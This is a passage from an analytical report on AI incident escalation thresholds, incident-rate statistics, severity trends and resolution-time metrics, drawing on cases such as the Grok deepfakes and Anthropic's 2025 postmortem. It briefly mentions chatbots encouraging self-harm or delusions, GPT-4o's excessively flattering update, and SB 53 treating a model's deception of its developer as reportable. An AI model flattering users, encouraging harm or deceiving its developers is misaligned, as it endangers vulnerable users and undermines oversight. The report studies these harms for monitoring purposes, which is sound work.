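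"Neither reached level 4" may refer to harm to individuals, and the 4 for psychological harm to everyone affected. But that can't explain why the deepfakes have two different aggregate scores. A 4 for psychological harm should also have ended the process at criterion 5, as it did for the espionage case, but the team went on to criterion 6.

The underlying problem is that nobody has defined how to add up harm on this scale. On the version of the MIT scale described earlier, up to 99 casualties count as level 3. The level 4 score for psychological harm seems to depend partly on the roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users a week who show warning signs, though the chatbot may not have harmed most of them. The deepfakes would reach level 4 for privacy if they had more than a million victims, but xAI, which makes Grok, holds the data needed to count them.

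The team's conclusion that the severity criterion is "essentially non-functional" for this kind of harm fits the evidence best. The cross-border criterion made up for this, but less reliably than the outcomes suggest. Twelve jurisdictions investigated the deepfakes. But most of the confirmed cases of psychological harm came from the United States, and the team inferred the international spread from the fact that people use the models everywhere. An internal register probably has no cross-border test, so a company that relied on severity alone could miss both the deepfakes and the psychological harm.

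The scale also didn't account for who was harmed. AI Forensics, a research organisation, found that nearly 10% of the Grok content it recovered showed minors in sexual activities, but this didn't raise the score. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's newer categories for psychological harm and child sexual exploitation fix part of the problem, but reviewers still need to know what counts as a 3 or a 4 when someone has become dependent on a chatbot.

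Gomez and colleagues propose raising severity scores for vulnerable groups, using flags that developers already have, such as predicted age. It would be better to raise only the potential score. A child who sees a chatbot's advice on self-harm may be in more danger than an adult, so the potential score should be higher. The realised score should depend on what happened to the child, because the flag can be wrong and a good description of the harm will already include its effect on the child.

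### Triggers that wait for confirmed harm

Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights becomes a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The developer can detect the theft, but if someone uses the weights in an attack months later, others will see the victims and the developer may never learn of the connection. By the time people are hurt, it is too late to contain the copies.

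Gomez and colleagues argue that escalation should not wait for harm if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. The three triggers in criterion 3 meet these conditions. SB 53 already makes a model's deception of its developer reportable, even if no one has been hurt.

A company can do the same by listing events that trigger level 5 procedures without a severity score. The list should include theft of model weights, but not a user's unsupported claim that the chatbot explained how to make a weapon, since many such claims will be false or describe information found in any school textbook. An expert should check the conversation within hours, and the company should escalate if the chatbot gave real help.

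Legal definitions can delay escalation too. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) notes that the serious-incident threshold is hard to apply uniformly. Staff would need to know which obligations apply and what breaches each one to recognise an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", and an engineer can't work that out during an emergency.

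Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes in advance. For a hiring tool, the company could consult a lawyer whenever the acceptance rate for one ethnic group falls a fifth below the rate for another. That gap should trigger a legal review rather than an automatic report, because it can have a lawful explanation and a single unlawful rejection won't show up in the rates.

### Minor harms that add up

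At the peak, Grok users were generating around 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might score 2 or 3 for severity, so a company that assessed each one separately would never have escalated the problem to its chief executive. SB 53 has a similar gap because it defines catastrophic risk by the harm from a single incident.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to assess recurring technology incidents together if they have the same apparent root cause and occur within six months. If their combined effect meets the criteria for a major incident, the firm must report them as one. The thresholds include more than 100,000 affected clients, a duration of over 24 hours and costs above €100,000.

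Gomez and colleagues use shorter windows for AI incidents than DORA's six months: about 30 days for a shared technical fault, 60 for a similar kind of deployment or group of users, and 90 for the same behaviour in different companies' models. The technical window looks too short, especially for faults that return after a repair. The invented company's email assistant caused five incidents between 14 October and 11 December, two of them after the supposed fix. A 30-day window ending on 11 December would have left out the first incident, while DORA's window would have included all five.

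A company can't add up severity levels the way clients and euros are added up under DORA, for the reasons given earlier, but it can count incidents. For example, three level 3 incidents with the same suspected cause within six months could trigger the level 4 procedure. Each incident would keep its score of 3. A suspected cause should be enough, because escalation gives engineers the time to confirm it.

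A single company can apply this only to its own incidents. If three companies' chatbots each encourage a few users' delusions, none may reach its own threshold. Gomez and colleagues conclude that finding such patterns requires a central body with data from several providers. Even that would not have been enough to detect the Russian influence campaign, which investigators found through intelligence work, journalism and media audits.

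### Harms without a start date

Some harms are always present at a low level. Gomez and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or more than 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. They also cite an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, which found a severe potential for "disempowerment", such as a distorted view of reality, in fewer than one in 1,000. These harms have no distinct start or end, and they cross borders every day. Criterion 6 would therefore keep them permanently escalated, which would give staff no reason to act on any particular day.

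Bank fraud never falls to zero, so banks track losses against a baseline and escalate when they exceed a set tolerance. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, call for the same approach to standing harms, with an acceptable baseline and a defined change that triggers escalation.

Suppose the invented company finds signs of a mental health crisis in 20 of every 100,000 conversations and sets its tolerance at 30. The company doesn't escalate while the rate stays at 20, but it does if a new model raises the rate to 35, even if no single conversation is worse than before.

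The choice of baseline affects which increases trigger escalation. If the company compares each week with the average of the previous four and escalates at 50% above it, a rate that grows by 5% a week will never trigger the rule. Each week will be only about 13% above the recent average, even though the rate grows more than twelvefold in a year. With a fixed baseline, the same 50% rule would trigger in the ninth week. The company also needs an absolute ceiling, because a high baseline can make serious harm look normal.

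For now, each developer decides for itself how much harm to tolerate. The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic can't be compared, because one company counts users, the other counts conversations, and they define the harm differently. Anthropic's analysis found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That increase could have triggered an escalation under a tolerance rule with a limit agreed in advance.

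A tolerance rule should never replace the rules for individual incidents. If a user in crisis dies after a chatbot encourages suicide, the company should escalate the death that day, even if the overall rate is falling.

### The cost of a low threshold

Many of these proposals would lead to more escalations. Suppose each one takes 15 hours of staff time, and the invented company considers only its realised severity scores this quarter:

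| Escalate from | Incidents escalated | Staff hours | Share at level 4 or 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Level 4 | 4 | 60 | 100% |
| Level 3 | 12 | 180 | 33% |
| Level 2 | 30 | 450 | 13% |

Starting escalation at level 3 is probably worth the extra 120 hours, because reviewers often disagree by one level and some incidents scored 3 may be 4s. Starting at level 2 would trigger an escalation about every three days, and seven out of eight would be minor.

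In general, escalating an incident makes sense when *p* × *L* > *C*, where *p* is the probability that the incident is serious, *L* is the harm that an early response would prevent and *C* is the burden of escalating. If *L* is equivalent to 300 staff hours and *C* to 15, the company should escalate whenever the probability is above 5%.

This calculation gives every false alarm the same weight, but a long run of them can make people stop paying attention, as Barrett and colleagues reported of drug regulators' duplicate alerts. An incident manager who has had 26 pointless calls in a quarter may well be slower to answer the next one.

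Authorities can also receive too many unnecessary reports. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 takes a broad view of what can cause a serious incident. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* lists misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and downtime among examples of malfunctions. These are reportable only if they lead to one of the four serious outcomes, but a cautious provider could report every outage to be safe. National authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of a notification, so each unnecessary report would leave them less time for the necessary ones.

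Sending near misses to a separate channel is better than raising the threshold for everything, which would lose reports that often teach lessons with little harm done. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, since people are reluctant to volunteer information to an agency that may fine them. US aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, alongside its mandatory rules. The invented company could do the same on a small scale by letting staff file near misses in a log that a safety analyst reads every week, and reserving the midnight calls for incidents that meet the escalation rules.

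## Measuring incident rates and severity trends

Incidents at the invented company rose by 33%, from 45 last quarter to 60 this quarter. The number of conversations doubled, so incidents per conversation fell by a third. Reports rose by 167%, from 90 to 240, so a manager who saw only the inbox would think the chatbot had become much more dangerous.

### What a count is made of

An incident count is the product of three quantities:

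incidents recorded = harm per use × amount of use × share of harms that reach the register

The share of harms that reaches the register is the hardest to observe. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, by Mengesha and colleagues, describes six filters between a harm and a public database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise AI's part in it, make a record that survives, and pass the record to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as within scope.

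If each filter lets through 70% of harms, about 12% reach the database. If people get better at recognising AI's part in harms, so that this filter lets through 90%, the count rises by 29% even if the number of harms stays the same.

Some harms are also more likely than others to pass the filters. If an American chatbot gives a shocking answer that goes viral, the incident is likely to pass all six. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist covers the story, and the model eventually goes out of use without anyone identifying the pattern.

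### The invented company's incident rate

Dividing incidents by conversations removes the effect of growing use. The company had 2.25 incidents per million conversations last quarter and 1.5 this quarter, so the rate fell by a third.

Some of that fall could be luck, because the number of independent rare events varies from one quarter to the next even when the risk stays the same. If *a* and *b* are the two incident counts, an approximate 95% interval for the ratio of the rates is

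ratio × *e*^(±1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*))

With counts of 45 and 60, the interval runs from 0.45 to 0.98. It only just excludes 1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the fall.

The formula assumes that incidents are independent, but six of the company's incidents involved the same outdated document index. Shared causes make counts vary more than the formula assumes. If the true variance were 1.5 times as large, the interval would run from 0.42 to 1.07, and the company could no longer rule out an unchanged rate.

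The interval also doesn't account for changes in reporting. Suppose half of all harms reached the register last quarter but only a third did this quarter, perhaps because a redesign hid the complaint button. The true rate would then be 4.5 per million in both quarters, and the apparent improvement would come entirely from the drop in reporting. The jump from two reports per incident to four doesn't rule this out, since a few well-publicised incidents can attract most of the reports.

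For severe incidents, chance is the bigger problem. There were two incidents at level 4 or above last quarter and four this quarter, and both counts give a rate of 0.10 per million conversations. The ratio of the two rates is 1, with an interval from 0.18 to 5.5, so the severe rate could have fallen by 82% or risen more than fivefold. The formula is only approximate with counts this small, and an exact calculation gives an even wider interval, from about 0.14 to 11.

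Even if the company had recorded no severe incidents this quarter, that would have been weak evidence that the rate had fallen. The two from last quarter would be the only ones in 60 million conversations over the two quarters. At a constant rate, each would have a one in three chance of occurring in last quarter's 20 million, so both would occur there 11% of the time. With equal exposure before and after a change, severe incidents would have to fall from about 24 to 12 for the confidence interval for the rate ratio to exclude 1. At four a quarter, the company would need a year and a half of data before the change and another year and a half after it. Most companies will change their model several times before then.

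The result also depends on which exposure the company divides by. Suppose incidents involving medical advice rose from 10 last quarter to 15 this quarter, while medical conversations grew from 1 million to 1.2 million and total conversations doubled. Medical incidents fell by 25% per million total conversations but rose by 25% per million medical conversations. The second rate is the useful one, because medical incidents happen only in medical conversations.

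### What growth in the public totals cannot show

Between 2 May and 5 December 2026, the number of entries in the OECD's AIM rose 34%, from about 14,652 to about 19,660. The AIID also added incidents faster than before. Atherton counted 109 new ones from February to April and 148 from May to July, which brought the numbering to 1,618. Neither increase is evidence that AI became a third more harmful.

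Many of the AIID's additions are old events. Only about a third of incidents 1471 to 1592 are dated within the three months when editors added them. Before the search of Kosovo's press described earlier, Atherton had been looking through other Balkan news sources for incidents that the database had missed.

The AIM's total also includes hazards, which made up five of its eight entries for 5 December. One hazard entry was about a $10 million fund that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance set up to prepare for AI threats to encryption.

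Counting incidents by the date they happened is better than counting them by the date they were added to the database, but it makes recent months look too safe because some incidents haven't been reported yet. The AIID charts this delay under "Reporting Lag" in its *Apps and Summaries*. In the AIID data used in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the average delay for self-driving cars was 170 days, while the median for deepfakes after 2021 was one day. A chart that includes both would show deepfakes overtaking self-driving car crashes in the latest months even if neither rate had changed.

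Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incident reports rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that 2025 had passed the 2024 total by October. But Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the AIID keeps revising its figures for past years, so any comparison between years should state when the data was downloaded. Comparing companies is harder still, because a company with many products will have more incidents recorded. Atherton and McGregor advise against presenting counts as comparative safety rates without "a defensible exposure denominator" and an account of coverage bias.

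The OECD uses news coverage as its denominator. According to its monitor's home page, AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), an OECD conference presentation, found that the number of incidents was rising while their share of AI-related events stayed stable. Neither trend measures safety, because the share of incidents would fall if journalists simply wrote twice as many stories about AI companies' stock prices.

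The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. This is a reasonable way to study attention, but the shares add up to 100%, so a wave of stories about deepfakes lowers privacy's share even if privacy violations continue as before.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues try to use public data to separate harm from exposure. An analyst first writes a narrow question that states who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and what period the question covers. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods, using direct measurements if they exist and otherwise partial sources or experts' estimates. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should give no answer.

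Comparing the two trends gives one of four classifications:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |

Their main case concerns conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The question is how often the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. Nobody publishes that number, so the team built it up in three steps:

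1. They estimated how many people in the US used any chatbot each week, from ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic and the share of its users in the US. The estimate rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had such a conversation each week. OpenAI had reported that figure for ChatGPT users with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.
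3. They applied a failure rate based on OpenAI's tests of its default models: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

The paper prints the last ratio upside down, as "3/1.7=0.55", but the conclusion is right. Exposure rose and harm per conversation fell, so the classification is "Mitigating". The label sounds more reassuring than it should, because there were still 1.6 million more harmful conversations than the year before, as the team acknowledges.

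They assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The tool then drew random values from those ranges many times and classified each draw, treating changes of less than about 5% as unclassifiable. It classified 58.6% of draws as "Mitigating", 31.6% as "Unclassifiable" and 9.8% as "Escalating". Those assumptions alone would give roughly 82%, 4% and 14%, so the tool evidently allows for some further uncertainty. In both cases, "Mitigating" is about six times as likely as "Escalating".

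These percentages describe the wrong uncertainty, because drawing harm and exposure independently treats them as separate pieces of evidence, which they aren't. The team calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the failure rate, so dividing harm by exposure largely cancels out the user numbers and returns the failure rate they put in. The fall from 60% to 33% is OpenAI's account of its own models, averaged over the year.

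Three assumptions therefore matter most. OpenAI's tests used deliberately challenging conversations, so the true failure rate was probably lower in both years. The tests also didn't cover models older than GPT-4o, although the estimate begins in January 2024. And the team applied the results to every chatbot, including companion apps such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users.

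The failure rate still falls under a fairly pessimistic version of that last assumption. If ChatGPT had two-thirds of these conversations in 2025 and no other chatbot improved, the overall rate would have fallen to about 42%, a ratio of 0.70 instead of 0.56. If OpenAI's tests reflect real use, chatbots plausibly became safer per conversation, but it would be unwise to apply that conclusion to Character.AI.

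Incident counts alone would have suggested the opposite. A search of the AIM for this kind of harm found eight matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After the team removed duplicates and general stories about chatbots and suicide, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AIID, matches rose from two to 12. An LLM estimated that those 12 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, nearly all of them from two general stories. The documented harms are useful as a minimum, but they can't show a trend.

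The method works less well for deliberate attacks because attackers don't publish how often they try, and failed attempts rarely reach the news. The team could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They could classify voice-clone fraud only by counting the people who might be targeted, which is a poor measure of how many actually were.

### Driverless cars and the public health approach

Driverless cars have a much better denominator, miles driven. Mengesha and colleagues cite Waymo's announcements that its cars had driven 100 million fully autonomous miles by July 2025 and more than 200 million by February 2026. The cars drove about as far in those seven months as in all the years before, so a crash count could rise steeply even while crashes per mile fell.

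Abraham and colleagues used California's records to test a method they had adapted from disease surveillance. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had to act on case numbers they knew to be incomplete, so they classified outbreaks into phases instead of waiting for exact rates. The team proposes six phases for a type of AI incident:

- no evidence that it has occurred
- rare
- expanding rapidly, without effective controls
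- persistently common, without effective controls
- still common, but with controls that reduce its rate and severity
- rare because controls work

The software corrects monthly counts for reporting delays, exposure and media attention, which it can measure with Google searches. It then looks for lasting shifts in the corrected counts and assigns a phase to each month.

California requires companies that test driverless cars to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. The phases produced by the AIID's incidents matched those produced by the state's collision reports in only 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.06. This suggests that news-based data aren't good enough. The two series had a correlation of only 0.12, and shifting one of them by up to six months to allow for late reporting didn't help much.

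The team also divided incidents by miles driven. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents was roughly flat while the number per million miles fell. They conclude that the incident numbers are explained by growing use rather than growing danger. McGregor, a co-author, told the NIST workshop that autonomous cars were getting safer per mile. That may well be true, but this analysis doesn't establish it, because a slope at least that steep would turn up about 27% of the time if there were no real trend (*p* = 0.274). It would be better to divide the state's own collision counts by its mileage figures, because both come from mandatory reports on the same cars.

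Because the software failed, Abraham and colleagues recommend that experts choose the phase, using the data as one input. They demonstrate this by reading the AIID's reports and picking out Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit after an accident in October 2023. This is a weak test because they already knew the industry's history. They also assume that companies rarely make their cars less safe and that risk therefore depends mainly on miles driven, but checking that assumption is part of a safety monitor's purpose.

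Their second case, deepfakes, has no mandatory reports to compare with. The team measured exposure by the number of "stars" that users had given eight deepfake projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The corrected series rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and stayed up for 43 months. But stars measure interest in a tool and are a poor measure of how many fakes people make with it. The full rules put the later period in the phase with effective controls, but the team overruled them because nobody had shown that any outside intervention had reduced the risk structurally.

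### Trends in severity

An incident rate can fall while the remaining incidents get worse, so a company needs to track severity separately. The invented company's register supports almost any conclusion:

| Measure | Last quarter | This quarter | Apparent trend |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Average severity level | 1.82 | 1.78 | Slightly better |
| Share of incidents at level 4 or above | 4.4% | 6.7% | Worse |
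| Incidents at level 4 or above, per million conversations | 0.10 | 0.10 | No change |
| Incidents at level 3 or above, per million conversations | 0.50 | 0.30 | Better |

The average is unreliable for the reasons given earlier. The share of severe incidents is consistent with the order of the levels, but it depends on how many mild incidents the company records. Here it rose because mild incidents became rarer relative to use, which is an improvement. If the company added a complaint button and recorded twice as many level 1 incidents as a result, the share would fall even though no injuries had been prevented.

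Public databases could have the reverse problem. Once chatbot errors stop being news, journalists may cover only the worst ones, and the share of severe incidents in the databases will rise even if the actual harm stays the same.

The best measure of a severity trend is the rate of incidents at or above a given level, reported with an interval. A rise in mild reports doesn't affect it, and it doesn't assume that the levels are evenly spaced. Its weakness is that it relies on few incidents. At level 3 or above, the ratio of the two quarters' rates is 0.60, with an interval from 0.26 to 1.39, so this apparent improvement could be due to chance. Any comparison also requires reviewers to apply the scale the same way in both periods.

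Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, propose a more elaborate method for comparing types of harm. They agree that severity levels are only ordered, and they want to avoid treating them as numbers. They used 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates direct, indirect and inferred harm separately in each of ten categories.

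They first calculate a score called AIH for each kind of rating. It plots the cumulative share of incidents against the rank of each severity level and takes the area under the curve. If straight lines join the points, and the ratings run from 0 to 5, the area is

AIH = (average rating + 0.5) / 6

AIH rises and falls exactly as the average does, so it still assumes evenly spaced levels. The published scores fit this formula. Direct environmental harm scores 0.2499, close to the 0.25 that a category would score if every incident in it were rated 1.

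The zonoid combines the three kinds of rating. It extends the Lorenz curve to several quantities at once. Economists use the Lorenz curve to plot how much of a country's income the poorest 10%, 20% and so on receive, and the Gini index to summarise that inequality in one number. To build a zonoid, the software takes every possible subset of the observations and plots its share of the observations against its share of each total. In this study, the observations are the five severity levels, and the totals are the numbers of incidents with direct, indirect and inferred ratings.

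The resulting index measures how unevenly incidents are spread across the levels, but it ignores which levels they are on. Swapping all level 1 incidents with all level 5 incidents would not change it. Environmental harm has the highest value, 0.4612. This is close to the value of about 0.4619 that the formula gives when every incident is on the same level for all three kinds of rating, because almost all incidents have the lowest environmental rating, which includes incidents with no environmental harm. Malicious content, which has the highest AIH score for direct harm, has the lowest value.

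Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index value doesn't mean greater severity or prevalence, but suggest it may help identify categories that deserve closer examination. On this evidence, the index would mostly direct attention to harms that AI incidents rarely cause. The study compares categories at one date and doesn't test the method on changes over time. A company should not use the index to judge whether its incidents are getting worse.

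### Control charts for rare events

A control chart lets analysts check incident data as they arrive, instead of waiting for a quarter to end to compare it with the last. It plots a count or rate over time, with limits that a stable process would rarely cross, usually three standard deviations from the average. For independent incidents, the standard deviation of the count is roughly the square root of the expected count.

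At this quarter's rate, the invented company expects 20 incidents in a month with 13.3 million conversations. The limits are 20 ± 3 × √20, so it should investigate a month with more than 33 incidents or fewer than seven. A very low month could mean that the chatbot had improved or that the complaint form had stopped working. If use grows, the company should recalculate the expected number and the limits, or growth alone will eventually push the count above the upper limit.

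This chart works poorly for incidents at level 4 or above because the company expects only 1.3 of them a month. The lower limit would be below zero, so the chart could never signal an improvement. Even if the rate stayed the same, about one month in four would have no incidents this severe.

For rare events, plotting the gap between consecutive incidents works better. The company should measure the gap in conversations, because doubling the number of conversations halves the average number of days between incidents even if the risk is unchanged. At 0.10 severe incidents per million conversations, the average gap is 10 million conversations. If the incidents are independent, the probability of a gap longer than *x* million conversations is *e*^(−*x*/10).

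A gap of more than 46 million conversations has a probability of about 1%, so it would be reasonable evidence of improvement. The chance that two more severe incidents follow within a million conversations of the last one is about 0.5%. If that happens, the company should look for a shared cause immediately instead of waiting for the quarterly figures.

Limits that look at one point at a time can miss a small but lasting change. In the deepfake data of Abraham and colleagues, the corrected series averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run mean for 43 months. It never came close to the two standard deviations that the team required for an "active outbreak". A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, detects this kind of shift by carrying small excesses forward:

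new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this month's incidents − allowance)

Suppose the company expects four incidents a month at level 3 or above and wants to detect a doubling to eight. A standard formula gives an allowance of (8 − 4) / ln(8/4), or about 5.8. If the next four months have 7, 8, 7 and 8 incidents, the running totals are 1.2, 3.4, 4.6 and 6.8. With an alarm at 6, the chart signals in the fourth month, although no month exceeds the ordinary limit of ten. The company can choose the alarm level by simulating how often a stable rate would set it off.

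All these limits depend on the baseline rate, which is uncertain because the company has recorded only six severe incidents in 60 million conversations. The true rate could plausibly be from about 0.04 to 0.22 per million. At the high end of that range, two more severe incidents would follow within a million conversations about 2% of the time instead of 0.5%. The company should therefore treat its early limits as provisional and recalculate them as incidents accumulate.

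## Measuring how long incidents last

An incident rate counts a three-minute leak the same as a three-week leak. To tell them apart, a company has to record when each incident began and ended. Many companies reduce these times to a mean time to resolution (MTTR) and treat a fall in it as progress. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, calls MTTR "a key indicator of security operations maturity". However, MTTR depends heavily on which moments the company chooses as the start and end, and it often rises after a real improvement.

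### Six points on the clock

The invented company's data leak on 21 October had six moments worth timing:

| Clock point | Definition | Time in the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The harm or near harm begins | 21 Oct, 09:00 |
| Detection | The company receives the first sign of it, such as an alert or a complaint | 21 Oct, 10:00 |
| Acknowledgement | A person takes responsibility for the response | 21 Oct, 10:15 |
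| Containment | The harm stops | 21 Oct, 12:00 |
| Fix | A change that removes the cause goes live | 21 Oct, 18:00 |
| Verified fix | Tests or later use confirm that the harm has not returned | 28 Oct, 09:00 |

Each common average is the mean time between two of these points. Mean time to detect runs from onset to detection, which took one hour in the leak. Mean time to acknowledge runs from detection to acknowledgement, which took 15 minutes. Mean time to contain runs from onset to containment, which took three hours.

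MTTR has no agreed start or end. The leak took two hours from detection to containment, nine hours from onset to fix, and seven days from onset to verified fix, and a company could call any of these its time to resolution. Rootly, which sells incident management software, lists four different measurements that share the abbreviation. Splunk's *What's MTTR?* notes that people use several of the terms interchangeably. A company that publishes an MTTR should therefore name both ends of the clock. For safety, the most important interval is from onset to containment, because the harm continues throughout it. (Legal reporting deadlines run on a separate clock.)

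An ordinary outage is fairly easy to time, although some have two plausible ends. On 4 March 2026, errors in OpenAI's services rose at about 4:26 pm and returned to normal at about 4:56 pm (OpenAI, 2026). In December 2024, all of OpenAI's services began to fail at 3:16 pm. Its API had substantially recovered by 5:36 pm but did not fully recover until 7:38 pm (OpenAI, 2024), so the API outage lasted either 2 hours 20 minutes or 4 hours 22 minutes.

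Harmful behaviour in an AI system is harder to time because the system usually keeps running and produces no error message. The outdated document index caused six of the invented company's incidents, each in a single conversation. But the fault did harm for at least 40 days, from the first known incident on 5 October to the repair on 14 November. When incidents share a fault, the company should time the fault as well as the incidents. The harm may have started earlier, and engineers may discover this only by searching old conversation logs. If the company has already deleted those logs, it should record the start as "on or before 5 October".

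### Timing the GPT-4o rollback

In spring 2025, OpenAI released the excessively flattering update to GPT-4o described earlier. A flattering answer doesn't necessarily harm anyone, but the company acknowledged that the update could also validate users' doubts and encourage impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives enough dates to reconstruct the timeline:

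| Date in 2025 | Event | Clock point |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | A small number of users try the update, and some expert testers feel that its behaviour is slightly off | Possible onset and detection |
| Thursday 24 to Friday 25 April | OpenAI releases the update to everyone | Onset for most users |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as it should | Detection, at the latest |
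| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem | Partial containment |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes around 24 hours | Containment, around 29 April |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI is still investigating and working on longer-term improvements | No fix yet |

OpenAI made its change on Sunday night, less than a day after reaching its conclusion that Sunday. About five days passed between the start of the release and the end of the rollback. Both are defensible measures of how long OpenAI took to respond, but neither includes the time to a fix. The rollback removed the faulty update without repairing it, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced the rollback while the company was still testing fixes. A register with only one "resolved" field can't show that the update had been rolled back but the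 fixes were still being tested.

If detection means the first time anyone noticed something wrong, the testers' remarks put OpenAI's detection before the release and make its time to detect negative. Nash, in *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, a talk on incident data, notes that negative durations are possible. Including one in an average would make the company look quicker to notice problems, even though it had noticed a warning sign and released the update anyway. The register should list such a case as a missed warning and start measuring time to detect at the release.

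### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Most of them probably harmed nobody, but timing a safety incident would raise the same problems.

| | Requests sent to the wrong servers | Corrupted output | Faulty choice of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | 5 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August |
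| First repair or rollback | 4 September | 2 September | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |
| Time from onset | 30 days | 8 days | 9 to 18 days |
| Unfinished when Anthropic published | Rollout of the repair on Amazon's platform | – | Repair of the underlying compiler bug |

Users began to complain in early August, but their reports were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August. If it had measured from then, it would have recorded the first fault as lasting about a week instead of 30 days.

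Several things delayed the discovery. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so Anthropic's tests missed the decline. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. Each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked random. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with a routine change the company had made that day to how it distributed requests among its servers.

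The first fault's end date is as unclear as its start date. On 9 September, Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), reported the fault resolved. But according to the post-mortem, the repair did not reach all of Anthropic's own platforms and Google's until 16 September, and the rollout on Amazon's was still under way. The status page also reported the third fault resolved, but three days later Anthropic found that it affected another model. The two accounts differ by a day on when the repair for that fault took effect, possibly because of time zones.

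The history of the third fault goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had repaired the root cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug that could also drop the most probable token. If Anthropic had closed the December case as "fixed", it would have recorded a quick resolution for a problem that returned eight months later in another form. It is similarly unclear whether the repair of 20 November fixed the invented company's email assistant, since two incidents followed it. Until engineers know whether the old fault returned, the register should show both the original containment date and the date the company reopened the case.

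Verifying a fix can take many tests if the fault is intermittent. The first of Anthropic's faults initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model. Even if every affected answer had been obviously wrong, a tester sending 100 requests would have had a 45% chance of missing the fault. The tester would have needed 373 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Why the mean misleads

Suppose twelve of the invented company's incidents, including the leak, took the following number of hours from detection to containment:

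1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12, 18, 180

The twelve incidents lasted 240 hours in total, so the mean is 20 hours. Eleven of them were shorter than the mean, and the longest contributed three-quarters of the total. The median, halfway between the sixth and seventh values, is 3.5 hours.

Mistakes in the register can change these figures a great deal. If the longest incident is still open and the software averages only closed ones, the mean falls to 5.5 hours, which makes the company look almost four times as fast as it is. Duplicates can also lower the mean, for example if the leak and other well-publicised incidents produced 24 extra tickets and staff closed each one as a repeat within an hour.

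| What the company counts | Records | Mean (hours) | Median (hours) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All twelve incidents | 12 | 20 | 3.5 |
| Only closed incidents | 11 | 5.5 | 3 |
| All twelve, plus 24 duplicates | 36 | 7.3 | 1 |
| Only closed incidents, plus 24 duplicates | 35 | 2.4 | 1 |

The company could report 20 hours or 2.4 hours for the same twelve incidents, even if no one closed a ticket early to improve the figures. The median is less sensitive to the longest incident, but duplicates still lower it to an hour.

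Even with a perfect register, MTTR can rise because the company has become safer. Suppose a new filter prevents the six incidents that took three hours or less. The six longer ones that remain have a mean of 38 hours, so MTTR nearly doubles even though the company has half as many incidents.

### Whether MTTR can detect an improvement

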